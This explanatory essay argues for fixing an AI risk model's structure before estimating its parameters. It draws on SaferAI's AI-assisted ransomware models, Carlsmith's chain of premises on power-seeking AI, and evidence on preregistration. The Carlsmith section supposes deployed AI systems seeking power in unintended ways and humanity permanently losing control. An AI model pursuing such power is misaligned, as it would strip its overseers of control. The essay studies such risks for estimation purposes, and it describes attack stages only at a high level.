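# Fixing the structure of an AI risk model before estimating its parameters

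## What an AI risk model contains and what can be fixed in advance

A quantitative AI risk model is an explicit calculation that links a hazard, such as an AI system's skill at writing malware, to the probability and size of a harm, such as a year's losses from ransomware. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined them. AI developers mostly test whether a system has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does, without estimating how much harm to expect. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act now calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define those methods, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026)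 finds no consensus on what they are.

An AI risk model has a structure and parameters. The structure is the set of events and quantities in the model, how they depend on one another, and the formula that combines them. The parameters are the numbers that go into the formula, such as a 60 percent chance that a break-in succeeds. Data on AI-enabled harm are scarce, so modellers usually get these numbers through expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates and ranges.

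This gives whoever builds the model many choices. They can add or drop a step, reword a question or average the answers differently, each for a respectable reason, and any of these changes can alter the result. Someone who makes them after seeing the result can steer it toward a figure that looks right, often without noticing. Empirical scientists address a similar problem with preregistration, which means writing down and dating the plan before looking at the data.

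### SaferAI's cyber risk models

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it. All nine models share one formula:

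expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. Each scenario combines an actor, a target and an attack method, and the team's categories allowed 560 combinations. They kept nine, favouring attacks that have been common and attacks where they expected AI to make a difference. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with $10 million to $50 million in revenue through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The group steals files, encrypts the company's systems and demands a ransom.

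The next step is decomposition, which divides one hard-to-estimate quantity into several smaller ones. Few people could say offhand how often such an attack succeeds, so the team split the attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts intruders' actions into 14 tactics. The ransomware model uses 11 of these tactics, including getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network.

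An attack's overall probability of success depends on how its stages combine. If an attacker needs every stage (AND), the probabilities multiply, so stages with chances of 60 and 50 percent give 30 percent together. If any one of several independent routes is enough (OR), the attack fails only if every route fails, so the same two chances give 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80 percent. SaferAI also has a CHOICE rule for cases where taking one route rules out the others. The choice between AND and OR is part of the model's structure, and in this example it changes the result from 30 to 80 percent without changing any parameter.

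In the third step, the team estimates the baseline, which is the risk when attackers have no useful help from AI. For the ransomware scenario, the most likely values are ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each per year. To get the figure of ten, the team assumed there were 700 affiliates of ransomware services worldwide and kept only those that are organised as ten-person groups, go after firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws.

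The most likely success rates for the stages that can fail range from 50 to 90 percent, and the team put the chance that a victim pays at 30 percent. When these values are multiplied, about 6 percent of attempts get through every technical stage and about 2 percent also end in payment. With 2,000 attempts a year, that makes roughly 38 paid ransoms. If each cost $1 million (an invented round figure), the expected harm would be $38 million a year.

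A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To check that such reviews catch errors, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with their rationales, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and SaferAI had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, so it provides little evidence of how carefully a reviewer would check without a warning.

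Step four is to choose risk indicators, which are measurable evidence about a parameter. The team chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Both still had room above the best scores at the time, which the method requires. The team assigned one benchmark to each parameter, even where the fit was poor. Several of the experts found it hard to say what skill at hacking puzzles implies about persuading a company to pay a ransom.

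The fifth step is to estimate uplift, the change in a parameter or in the total risk that comes from access to an AI system. The team asked experts to imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and then to estimate, for example, the chance that the criminals get into the network with its help. They repeated this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The answers form an indicator mapping, which gives a parameter value for each benchmark level. The team can then convert a new AI system's score into a risk estimate without new interviews. Nine human experts gave the estimates for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five security professionals.

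The last step is to combine the parameter estimates into a total. The $38 million example multiplied most likely values to show how the formula works. Murray and colleagues call this "statistically unsound" as a way to estimate the total, because the product of several most likely values is neither the most likely total nor the average one. They use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws one value for each parameter from the range an expert gave, runs the formula, records the total and repeats this many times, producing a spread of possible totals. All the values in a single run come from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together.

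In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated harm above the baseline. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by depositing a dated plan of its hypotheses, data collection and analysis before they see the results. Medicine adopted the practice first. The US National Institutes of Health opened the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, and in 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new trials only if the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Psychologists took up preregistration in the 2010s, after several well-known findings failed to replicate, and many register their plans on the Open Science Framework, a free online service.

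Registering a plan in advance lets readers tell planned analyses from exploratory ones. In a planned analysis, the researcher chose the outcome and the test before seeing the data, while in an exploratory one, the data helped to suggest them. Suppose a drug does nothing and a researcher checks 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one "significant" result is then 64 percent. If the researcher reports only that result, readers will think the chance of a false alarm was 5 percent. Exploratory analysis is still legitimate and is often where ideas come from.

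### Four things a modeller can fix

In risk modelling, the equivalent of a registered plan is a specification, a dated document that the modeller completes before any result is known. After a set date, called the freeze, the modeller can change it only through a dated amendment that gives a reason. A full specification covers the question and its threshold, the structure, the elicitation protocol, and the rules for updating.

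The question should specify exactly which quantity the model estimates. SaferAI's models estimate expected annual damage in US dollars, while a regulator might prefer the probability that damage exceeds some amount. The choice matters because the totals are lopsided. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' answers produced such a long tail of very bad outcomes that the average lies above the range holding the middle half of the simulated results. A team could therefore find the average above a safety threshold and the median (the middle result) below it. If the team has not said beforehand which of the two it will compare with the threshold, it can choose the one that gives the verdict it prefers.

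Fixing the structure means committing to the list of steps, the AND and OR relations and the formula, including what the formula leaves out. SaferAI's formula has no term for whether criminals can get past an AI company's safeguards. Murray and colleagues omitted it because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards on leading models, and they describe how a later version could include it as a multiplier. Leaving the term out amounts to setting it at 100 percent. A modeller who set it at 50 percent would halve the estimated risk that AI adds, even if every expert's answer stayed the same. Both versions are defensible, so it matters when the modeller chooses between them.

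The elicitation protocol is the written procedure for choosing experts, informing them, questioning them and combining their answers. Small details of the protocol can change even the direction of a result. In two of SaferAI's scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, access to the AI of late 2025 appeared to lower the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. It was also partly an artefact, because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the skewed ones in the baseline, and this alone lowered the averages. SaferAI published the unexpected result with this explanation. If another team had instead reworded the prompt until the drop disappeared, readers could not have told whether the team had fixed a flaw in the protocol or only made the result look better.

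Updating rules specify which new evidence will change the estimate and how. An indicator mapping is one such rule, but it covers only new scores on the chosen benchmark. It doesn't cover cases where companies improve their defences or criminals start doing something the model has no step for.

### Why a structure is harder to fix than a statistical test

In a registered trial, researchers choose their analysis before the patients supply the data, so they can't know what result it will give. A risk model may never have such a dataset. Its result is calculated from judgments, some of them made by the people who chose the structure, and anyone multiplying the estimates as they come in can see where the total is heading. Modelers therefore have to fix the structure before anyone makes the first estimate, rather than waiting for data.

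SaferAI's estimate of 200 attempts per year shows how judgments can rest on other judgments. The team first calculated how many attacks a ten-person group has the working hours for, and got six a week. They thought a group was unlikely to manage that many, so they halved the figure, which gives about 150 a year. A second estimate, from historical counts of successful attacks, gave 350. A third, based on how often a group needs a payout to stay motivated, gave 400. The team settled on 200, giving the first estimate the most weight. The two higher estimates assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed technically, but the most likely values in the team's table multiply to about 6 percent.

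The team published all of this with its reasons, and nothing in it suggests that anyone was aiming for a particular total. But the team chose 200 without a published rule for weighing the three routes, and choosing 400 would have doubled the baseline.

Registration also protects a statistical test's error rate. A 5 percent false-alarm rate is a mathematical property that holds only if the choice of test did not depend on the data. A risk estimate built from expert judgment has no such error rate to protect. Freezing its structure can show that the modeller did not choose the structure for the answer it gave, but it cannot fix a badly chosen structure. Events may not expose the mistake either. Jackson and colleagues observe that the usual way to validate a risk model is to compare it with what happened, and that the catastrophes these models concern have not happened.

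The most serious practical objection to fixing the structure in advance is that people learn what it should be by building the model. SaferAI developed its method by repeatedly building cyber risk models, and went back several times to four cybersecurity experts to refine the list of scenarios. If the team had fixed everything on the first day, the resulting structure would probably have been worse. This is a good reason to explore before fixing the structure, and to label the early estimates as exploratory, but it doesn't justify leaving the structure open while the final estimate is being made.

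### How far AI risk modelling has come

Jackson and colleagues, whose 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, define a risk model's architecture as the structural choices that modellers make *before* they estimate any specific parameter. This definition puts the two kinds of work in the right order, but it does not require a dated record of the choices or rule out changing them later. The paper adds that these choices are difficult to revisit, which is true once experts have spent up to a month working part-time on a single model, as SaferAI's method can require. Changing a formula takes only a minute while the model is still a spreadsheet containing the team's own guesses.

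The field has not agreed on what a structure should look like, either. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals. SaferAI's follows an attack step by step and holds defences constant. The other, by a group that includes several of the workshop paper's authors, represents defensive measures explicitly in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables in which each one's probabilities depend on those that feed into it. When two groups model the same threat with different structures, their results are hard to compare. Without an agreed structure, each group also has more freedom to choose its own, and outsiders have less of a standard for judging that choice.

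Preregistration comes up in this literature for other purposes. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope to preregister predictions about uplift studies, experiments that compare how people perform a task with and without AI. That would be a valuable test of a finished model's output, but it would not show whether someone had adjusted the model during its development. Jackson and colleagues mention preregistered risk thresholds, which they expect would need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory work does. Neither paper describes a model whose builders registered its structure before estimating its parameters. SaferAI has published much of what a specification would contain, including its formulas, its question wording and its reasons for keeping or dropping each step of the ransomware attack, but it published them together with the results.

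Public registration also raises a problem that psychologists seldom face, because a detailed model of an attack can help attackers. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, with general insights open to everyone and scenario details reserved for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested that sharing a model's structure is often more useful than sharing its parameter values, which can be more sensitive and apply less well to other settings.

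## How much the choice of structure can change the estimate

Suppose a regulator will require extra safeguards on an AI system if it expects ransomware groups using that system to cause more than $25 million of damage a year. A modeller estimates that 50 groups will each make 40 attempts a year and that each successful attempt will cause $500,000 of damage. The numbers in this example are invented.

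The modeller divides an attack into four steps. A group gets into a company's network through a software flaw (a 10 percent chance), gains administrator rights (50 percent), spreads to other machines (50 percent) and encrypts the files before anyone stops it (80 percent). If the group needs all four steps, 2 percent of attempts succeed (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). With 2,000 attempts, that means 40 successes and $20 million of damage, which is under the threshold.

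A colleague points out that groups also get in by phishing, which works 8 percent of the time. If every group tries both routes and the two are independent, the chance of getting in rises to 1 − (0.90 × 0.92), or 17.2 percent, and the estimate rises to $34.4 million. Another colleague thinks the two middle steps depend on the same skill, so that any group able to gain administrator rights can also spread. If so, the model should have one 50 percent step instead of two, which gives $40 million with only the original entry route. Adopting both suggestions gives $68.8 million.

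| Structure | Attempts that succeed | Expected damage per year | Against the $25 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one entry route | 2.00% | $20.0 million | Below |
| Second entry route | 3.44% | $34.4 million | Above |
| Middle steps as one shared skill | 4.00% | $40.0 million | Above |
| Both changes | 6.88% | $68.8 million | Above |

Adding phishing to the model raises the estimate from $20 million to $68.8 million without revising any of the original probabilities. To get the same increase by changing a parameter, the modeller would have to raise the chance of getting in through a software flaw from 10 to 34.4 percent. A reviewer would ask why the modeller had made that change, whereas adding phishing just looks thorough.

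Both suggestions also depend on further choices. If each group picks one entry route per attempt, and half of them pick phishing, the chance of getting in is 9 percent and the estimate falls to $18 million, so adding a route can lower the total. With the shared skill, the estimate depends on the chance that a group spreads *given that* it already has administrator rights. The estimate is $20 million if that chance is 50 percent and $40 million if it is 100 percent, and it crosses the threshold at 62.5 percent. An expert who is asked only "How likely is a group to spread?" may not assume that the group already has administrator rights.

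Defensible reasons to lower the estimate are just as easy to find. Someone who dislikes the $34.4 million figure could add a fifth step for the chance that the victim has no usable backups. If that chance is 70 percent, the estimate falls to $24.1 million, back under the threshold.

Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve this, because no run will include a phishing attack, however wide the ranges on the four original steps. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not about which structure is right (structural uncertainty), unless the modeller runs several structures.

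### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the same kind of chain for a much larger harm. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI systems by 2070. His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

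1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
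4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent, a figure he later raised. Using low and then high values for the same six factors gave him a range from about 1 to 40 percent.

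Carlsmith lists three ways in which such a chain can mislead. People struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so they treat the premises as more independent than they are, as with the shared skill in the ransomware example. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the final estimate. Finally, the conclusion can come true even if a premise is false, just as a criminal can get in by phishing. Carlsmith thought this last effect was small, perhaps one or two percentage points.

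As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak evidence that the structure made no difference, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions and could hardly avoid aiming for a total he already knew. He also doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

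### Which side gets the chain

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he thought Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate was far too low, partly because of the model's structure. He considers someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving every step a probability near one half. With *n* steps, the estimate is then about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5 percent and six give about 1.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worried that the number of steps had largely produced it.

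Soares's deeper complaint is that a chain of conditions for disaster makes safety the default. Disaster requires every condition to hold, so doubt about any of them raises the estimated chance of survival. A modeller could instead list conditions for survival. In Soares's example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy (75 percent) and researchers take it seriously in a competent way (60 percent). Multiplying these moderate probabilities gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares did not endorse the numbers, but they show how much the estimate can depend on whether the modeller lists conditions for disaster or for survival.

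Carlsmith defended the original structure in his replies to these comments. He argued that some claims need many things to happen together, such as winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The modeller has to find out how many separate conditions a claim has, and Carlsmith thought three was close to the minimum for this one. He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. If humanity had a 40 percent chance of surviving when one or more of the conditions failed, its overall chance would be 53.5 percent instead of 22.5 percent.

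Soares also gave his own numbers for both of Carlsmith's chains, getting 77 percent from the three-step chain and 69 percent from the six-step chain. He blamed the difference on the bias he had just described. These were quick guesses, but they suggest that structure has a modest effect for someone who is watching out for that bias. The gap between Soares's 77 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent is much larger, even though both estimates use the same three-step structure. Most of their disagreement was therefore about the parameters, although Soares would say that the structure had influenced the parameters Carlsmith chose.

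### Putting the events in time

Carlsmith's chain includes the probability that each event happens, but not which happens first. Froolow, whose background is in health economics, rebuilt it as a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Froolow took the dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk, simulated the race thousands of times, and counted which outcome came first. The race gave a 6.7 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, compared with 9.8 percent from a chain like Carlsmith's that used the survey's probabilities.

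The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that uses only these medians always puts the solution a few years after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and the simulation includes their answers.

Froolow kept the probability of each step at the survey average in both versions, so the drop comes from the timing. The comparison is still not a pure test of structure, because the race model needs dates that the chain model doesn't use. Some of the missing AI risk was also reassigned to other disasters rather than eliminated. Froolow had set out to find an assumption whose removal would change the result, so the exercise shows that a reasonable structural change can remove a third of the estimate, but not that a typical one does. Froolow did not claim that the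 race model was better overall, and pointed out that it treats alignment as a single event that eliminates the risk.

The formula for combining people's answers can matter even more. In a companion essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Froolow kept a six-step chain and asked 42 people for a probability at each step. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 percent. Froolow's best estimate from the same survey was 1.6 percent, with better-than-even odds that the true risk is under 3 percent.

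The same answers can produce different estimates depending on how they are combined. Suppose a model has two steps, and for each step half the respondents answer 10 percent and half answer 90 percent. The average for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. If a computer instead draws an answer for each step separately, the four equally likely products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their average is still 25 percent, but three times out of four the result is below 10 percent, because one low answer is enough to make the product low. If the computer keeps each person's answers together, as SaferAI does, and the same people give the high answer for both steps, the result is either 1 or 81 percent, and the average rises to 41 percent.

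Most of the early numerical work used one structure. Froolow searched two online forums where people discuss AI risk and found eleven models with explicit steps and probabilities. These were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it that put new numbers into much the same chain of steps. A team from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project later turned the chain into an interactive program. The team's paper, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, reports a median estimate of 9.15 percent among reviewers, but has no figure for a few who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps. The median therefore leaves out some of the people who disagreed most with the structure.

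### Separate teams, the same hazard

Everyone in these AI examples knew Carlsmith's estimate before giving their own. Industrial safety has cleaner tests, in which several teams assess the same hazard separately. In the European ASSURANCE project, seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the work and compared the results, and Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues published the final report in 2002.

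The teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude, and they also disagreed considerably about the consequences. Teams that used probabilities still agreed fairly well on which accidents mattered most, but teams that used a deterministic approach, which judges accidents mainly by their severity, could rank them completely differently. The coordinators looked for the causes of these differences by splitting the calculations into small parts and comparing them one at a time.

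The disagreement had several sources, including failure data, the modelling of consequences and the choice of which events to include, so structure explains only part of it. One plant is also a small sample. But the teams' results spread widely even though they had no obvious stake in a high or low answer. Analyst freedom, the range of defensible choices open to a modeller, can have large effects even when modellers have no motive to favour a particular result.

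Linkov and Burmistrov came closer to isolating the modellers' own effect on the estimates in *Model Uncertainty and Choices Made by Modelers*, published in 2003. They analysed exercises run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which different groups predicted how radioactive contamination would pass into fruit in three scenarios. Where the description left room for interpretation, the groups' first predictions differed by as much as seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten million. After several meetings about specific assumptions, the differences shrank to between one and three orders of magnitude, depending on the scenario. Uncertainty about parameters, measured with Monte Carlo simulation, may have accounted for a little over one order of magnitude, so it mattered less than how the groups interpreted the problem.

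The narrowing after the meetings is harder to interpret. Groups that find they were answering different questions should converge once they agree on the question. But groups may also move towards the middle because they can see they are far from everyone else, and the final numbers would look the same in either case. A written record of each group's assumptions before and after the meetings would help to distinguish these explanations.

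### When the modeller has a stake in the answer

Health economics has the best evidence on whether people's interests influence such choices, because its thousands of models all produce the same kind of number. A cost-effectiveness model estimates a treatment's cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, where one QALY is a year in full health. Insurers and health services compare that cost with a threshold, which in the United States has often been $50,000. A manufacturer has a much better chance of selling a drug whose cost per QALY is below the threshold.

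Sampson and Wrightson (2017), in *Model Registration*, give four reasons why health economic models are easier to distort than the analysis of a clinical trial. The analyst picks parameters from many sources instead of one study, decides whose costs and benefits count, often projects the results of a short trial over a patient's lifetime, and has to make simplifying assumptions. All four have counterparts in AI risk modelling. For example, the equivalent of the lifetime projection might be estimating next year's ransomware losses from a benchmark score.

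*Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell, Urbach and colleagues, 2006) examined 494 studies with 1,433 cost-per-QALY ratios. The median ratio was about $13,000 in studies with industry funding and $27,000 in those with other declared funding. After adjustment for other study characteristics, industry funding multiplied the odds of a ratio below $50,000 by 3.2. For example, if 60 percent of independently funded ratios were below $50,000, about 83 percent of industry-funded ratios would be. Studies with better methods were less likely to report ratios below $20,000.

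In 2022 Xie and Zhou, also writing in the BMJ, found much the same in more than 8,000 analyses from a later version of the same registry. Industry sponsorship roughly doubled the odds of a ratio below $50,000 and roughly tripled the odds of one below $100,000. Among studies in which the treatment improved health at extra cost, the ratios were about a third lower in sponsored studies.

Neither correlation shows that anyone tuned a model. Companies may pay for studies mainly when they already expect a good result, or drop unpromising products before anyone models them. They may also leave bad results unpublished, which is a serious problem but different from tuning. Bell and colleagues said they could not tell these explanations apart.

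They also saw a possible sign of steering in the small number of ratios between $50,000 and $100,000, just above the usual threshold. They counted 712 ratios below $20,000, 262 from $20,000 to $50,000, 155 from $50,000 to $100,000, and 304 above that. These counts are weak evidence of steering, because a smooth distribution with a long upper tail could look much the same.

Comparisons of estimates for the same product are more informative. Bell and colleagues cite an analysis of submissions to NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Manufacturers' ratios were significantly lower than those of academic assessors who had examined the same technologies. Better products can't explain the difference, though this doesn't prove that the academics were right.

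The review *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* also reports that every company-sponsored study of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found the sponsor's statin to be good value against whatever it was compared with, including competing statins. Rival companies can't all be right about the same comparison unless they looked at different patients, doses or prices.

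AI risk modelling has too few published models for a count like this, but an AI company has commercial reasons to prefer a low estimate, and an organisation that raises money to reduce AI risk may find a high one useful. The pressure need not be financial. Carlsmith warned readers that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues "heavily selected for being concerned", and that he expected this to affect his thinking in ways he could not fully correct.

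### Why it matters when the model came first

If the ransomware modeller ends up with the $40 million structure, does it matter whether they chose it before or after seeing the other totals? Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar question. A hypothesis *predicts* a result if someone proposed the hypothesis before knowing the result, and *accommodates* the result if someone built the hypothesis to fit it. The usual example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which accommodated some sixty known elements and predicted new ones, including gallium, discovered in 1875. Many people feel that gallium should count as stronger evidence for the table than an element Mendeleev already knew, though historians disagree about how much the predictions swayed chemists at the time.

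John Maynard Keynes made a well-known case against this feeling in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), arguing that it makes no difference whether someone thought of a hypothesis before or after examining the evidence. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, compared with if it is false. Neither probability depends on when someone thought of the hypothesis. If gaining administrator rights and spreading through a network take the same skill, the $40 million structure is equally accurate whether the modeller wrote it down on Monday or Friday.

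Peter Lipton accepted that whether a hypothesis came before or after a result doesn't in itself change how well the result supports it, but argued in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that the order is evidence of how the hypothesis was made. A scientist who already knows the result has a reason to fudge the hypothesis to fit it, by adding an awkward assumption or bending an existing one, which a scientist who doesn't know the result can't do. Other people usually can't judge every assumption for themselves, so they can use the order as indirect evidence of the hypothesis's quality.

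Hitchcock and Sober made the danger more precise in 2004, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Overfitting means matching the accidents in a set of data as well as the pattern. A straight line will miss most of ten scattered points on a graph. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten, but it will usually predict an eleventh badly. A researcher who saw every point before drawing her curve may have overfitted. If she drew it from the first five points and it then came close to the other five, she probably didn't.

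Hitchcock and Sober conclude that prediction is better only in some cases. A researcher who fits all the data at once has more to learn from, and she can use a method that penalises every extra adjustable parameter. If we know she did that properly, we may have no more reason to trust a researcher who predicted some of the data. So prediction matters most when outsiders can't see how someone arrived at the hypothesis. Regulators are usually in this position, because they receive a finished risk model and know nothing about the earlier versions.

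Tuning is worse in risk models because the scientist in these examples at least fits real observations, while a risk modeller may have none behind the change. If a ransomware modeller switches to the shared-skill structure because police records show 80 successful attacks last year, that is a sensible use of evidence, although one total can't settle the structure, since a better entry route could also produce 80 successes. But if the modeller switches because $20 million "looked too low", the model fits only the modeller's own expectation. The result then repeats that expectation, and a reader who takes it for independent support counts one opinion twice.

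The expectation may still be sound. Someone who has investigated ransomware for ten years may know that $20 million is too low without being able to say which step is wrong. In that case the modeller can keep the structure and report the expert's figure next to the calculated one, so readers can see the disagreement.

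## What preregistration has achieved in trials, psychology and health economics

Medicine has the longest record of evidence on whether fixing choices in advance improves published research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked, such as deaths or heart attacks. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

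In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some measure of heart health other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported a success, depending on how many of the two real successes are among the 12. That is close to the earlier rate. It suggests how much the earlier researchers could have gained by switching outcomes, though it doesn't prove that they did.

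Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparisons don't explain it, because about 60 percent of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made the results more favourable. Improvements in routine heart care are harder to rule out, because they leave less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in running nearly 80 percent of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because several things changed at once, Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the drop.

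A change in what trials measured may also explain part of the decline, because 10 of the 17 early successes in their list were improvements in things like blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, which are easier to change than survival. But successes also fell among trials that measured illness or death, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

The dates in the same list are a bigger problem. For 18 of the 25 registered trials, funding began before 2000, the year the registry opened, so those teams registered before publishing but after starting. Registration could still have kept them from switching outcomes at the end, but readers had to trust that they hadn't changed anything earlier. Readers would have to trust a risk modeller in the same way if the modeller filed a specification the week before publishing.

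### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration

Some psychology journals offer a stricter arrangement called a registered report. Before anyone knows the results, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

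This gap could have several causes. Registered reports make it harder for researchers to adjust the analysis, but they also prevent journals from rejecting studies for finding nothing. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt. Scheel and colleagues may have raised the 96 percent figure by counting partial support as support, as van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preregistration in practice*.

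Van den Akker and colleagues studied preregistration without the journal's promise to publish. They paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same year. They had predicted fewer positive results in the preregistered group, but 69 percent of its results were positive, against 68 percent in the unregistered group. The preregistered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and the researchers had more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed (55 percent against 23 percent). These differences may arise because careful researchers are more likely to preregister.

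Van den Akker and colleagues' counting method could have hidden a real difference. In the preregistered studies, they counted only tests that matched a planned hypothesis. In the unregistered studies, they counted nearly every result, including minor ones that authors had less reason to make significant, which probably lowered the figure for that group.

Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, is a useful comparison because most scientists think the effects don't exist. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) examined a registry that the University of Edinburgh has run since 2012. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and ask for changes to almost all of them. Once testing begins, researchers can't change or withdraw the plan. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies and 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from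 the same journals.

If psychic ability doesn't exist, sound tests should support about 5 percent of hypotheses by chance. The unregistered studies supported 47 percent, and the registered studies supported 16 percent. Even 16 percent is too high, perhaps because registration doesn't fix a badly run experiment in which participants pick up accidental cues. Missing results could also have affected that figure, since only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies had posted any. The comparison has weaknesses. Watt helped to found the registry, and she and Wiseman coded the results. The unregistered group also contained only published papers, so journals' preference for positive findings may explain part of the gap.

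Wiseman and Watt suggest that registration works when someone examines the plan closely, which would explain why van den Akker and colleagues found no effect. Evidence from sports science fits this explanation. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) checked 2,006 articles from 2024. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45 percent of preregistered papers and 57 percent of the others. But in 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, the original plan had a different hypothesis or none.

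*Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measurements to psychological traits, also found a modest gap, though only 26 of the 515 studies it reviewed mentioned a preregistration.

| Share of results that were positive | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Heart trials (Kaplan and Irvin) | 8% | 57% |
| Psychology, registered reports (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
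| Psychology, ordinary preregistration (van den Akker and colleagues) | 69% | 68% |
| Parapsychology, reviewed plans (Wiseman and Watt) | 16% | 47% |
| Sports science (Bennett and colleagues) | 45% | 57% |
| Brain studies with at least one significant link (*Brain Association Studies in 2024*) | 81% | 97% |

None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register or not. The two psychology rows also used different counting methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of a journal's review.

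### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked how closely researchers followed their preregistered plans. They examined every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles relied on 38 plans, and 11 of these could not be checked. The team couldn't identify or find the final version of four, and the other seven lacked something basic, such as a sample size or a statistical analysis.

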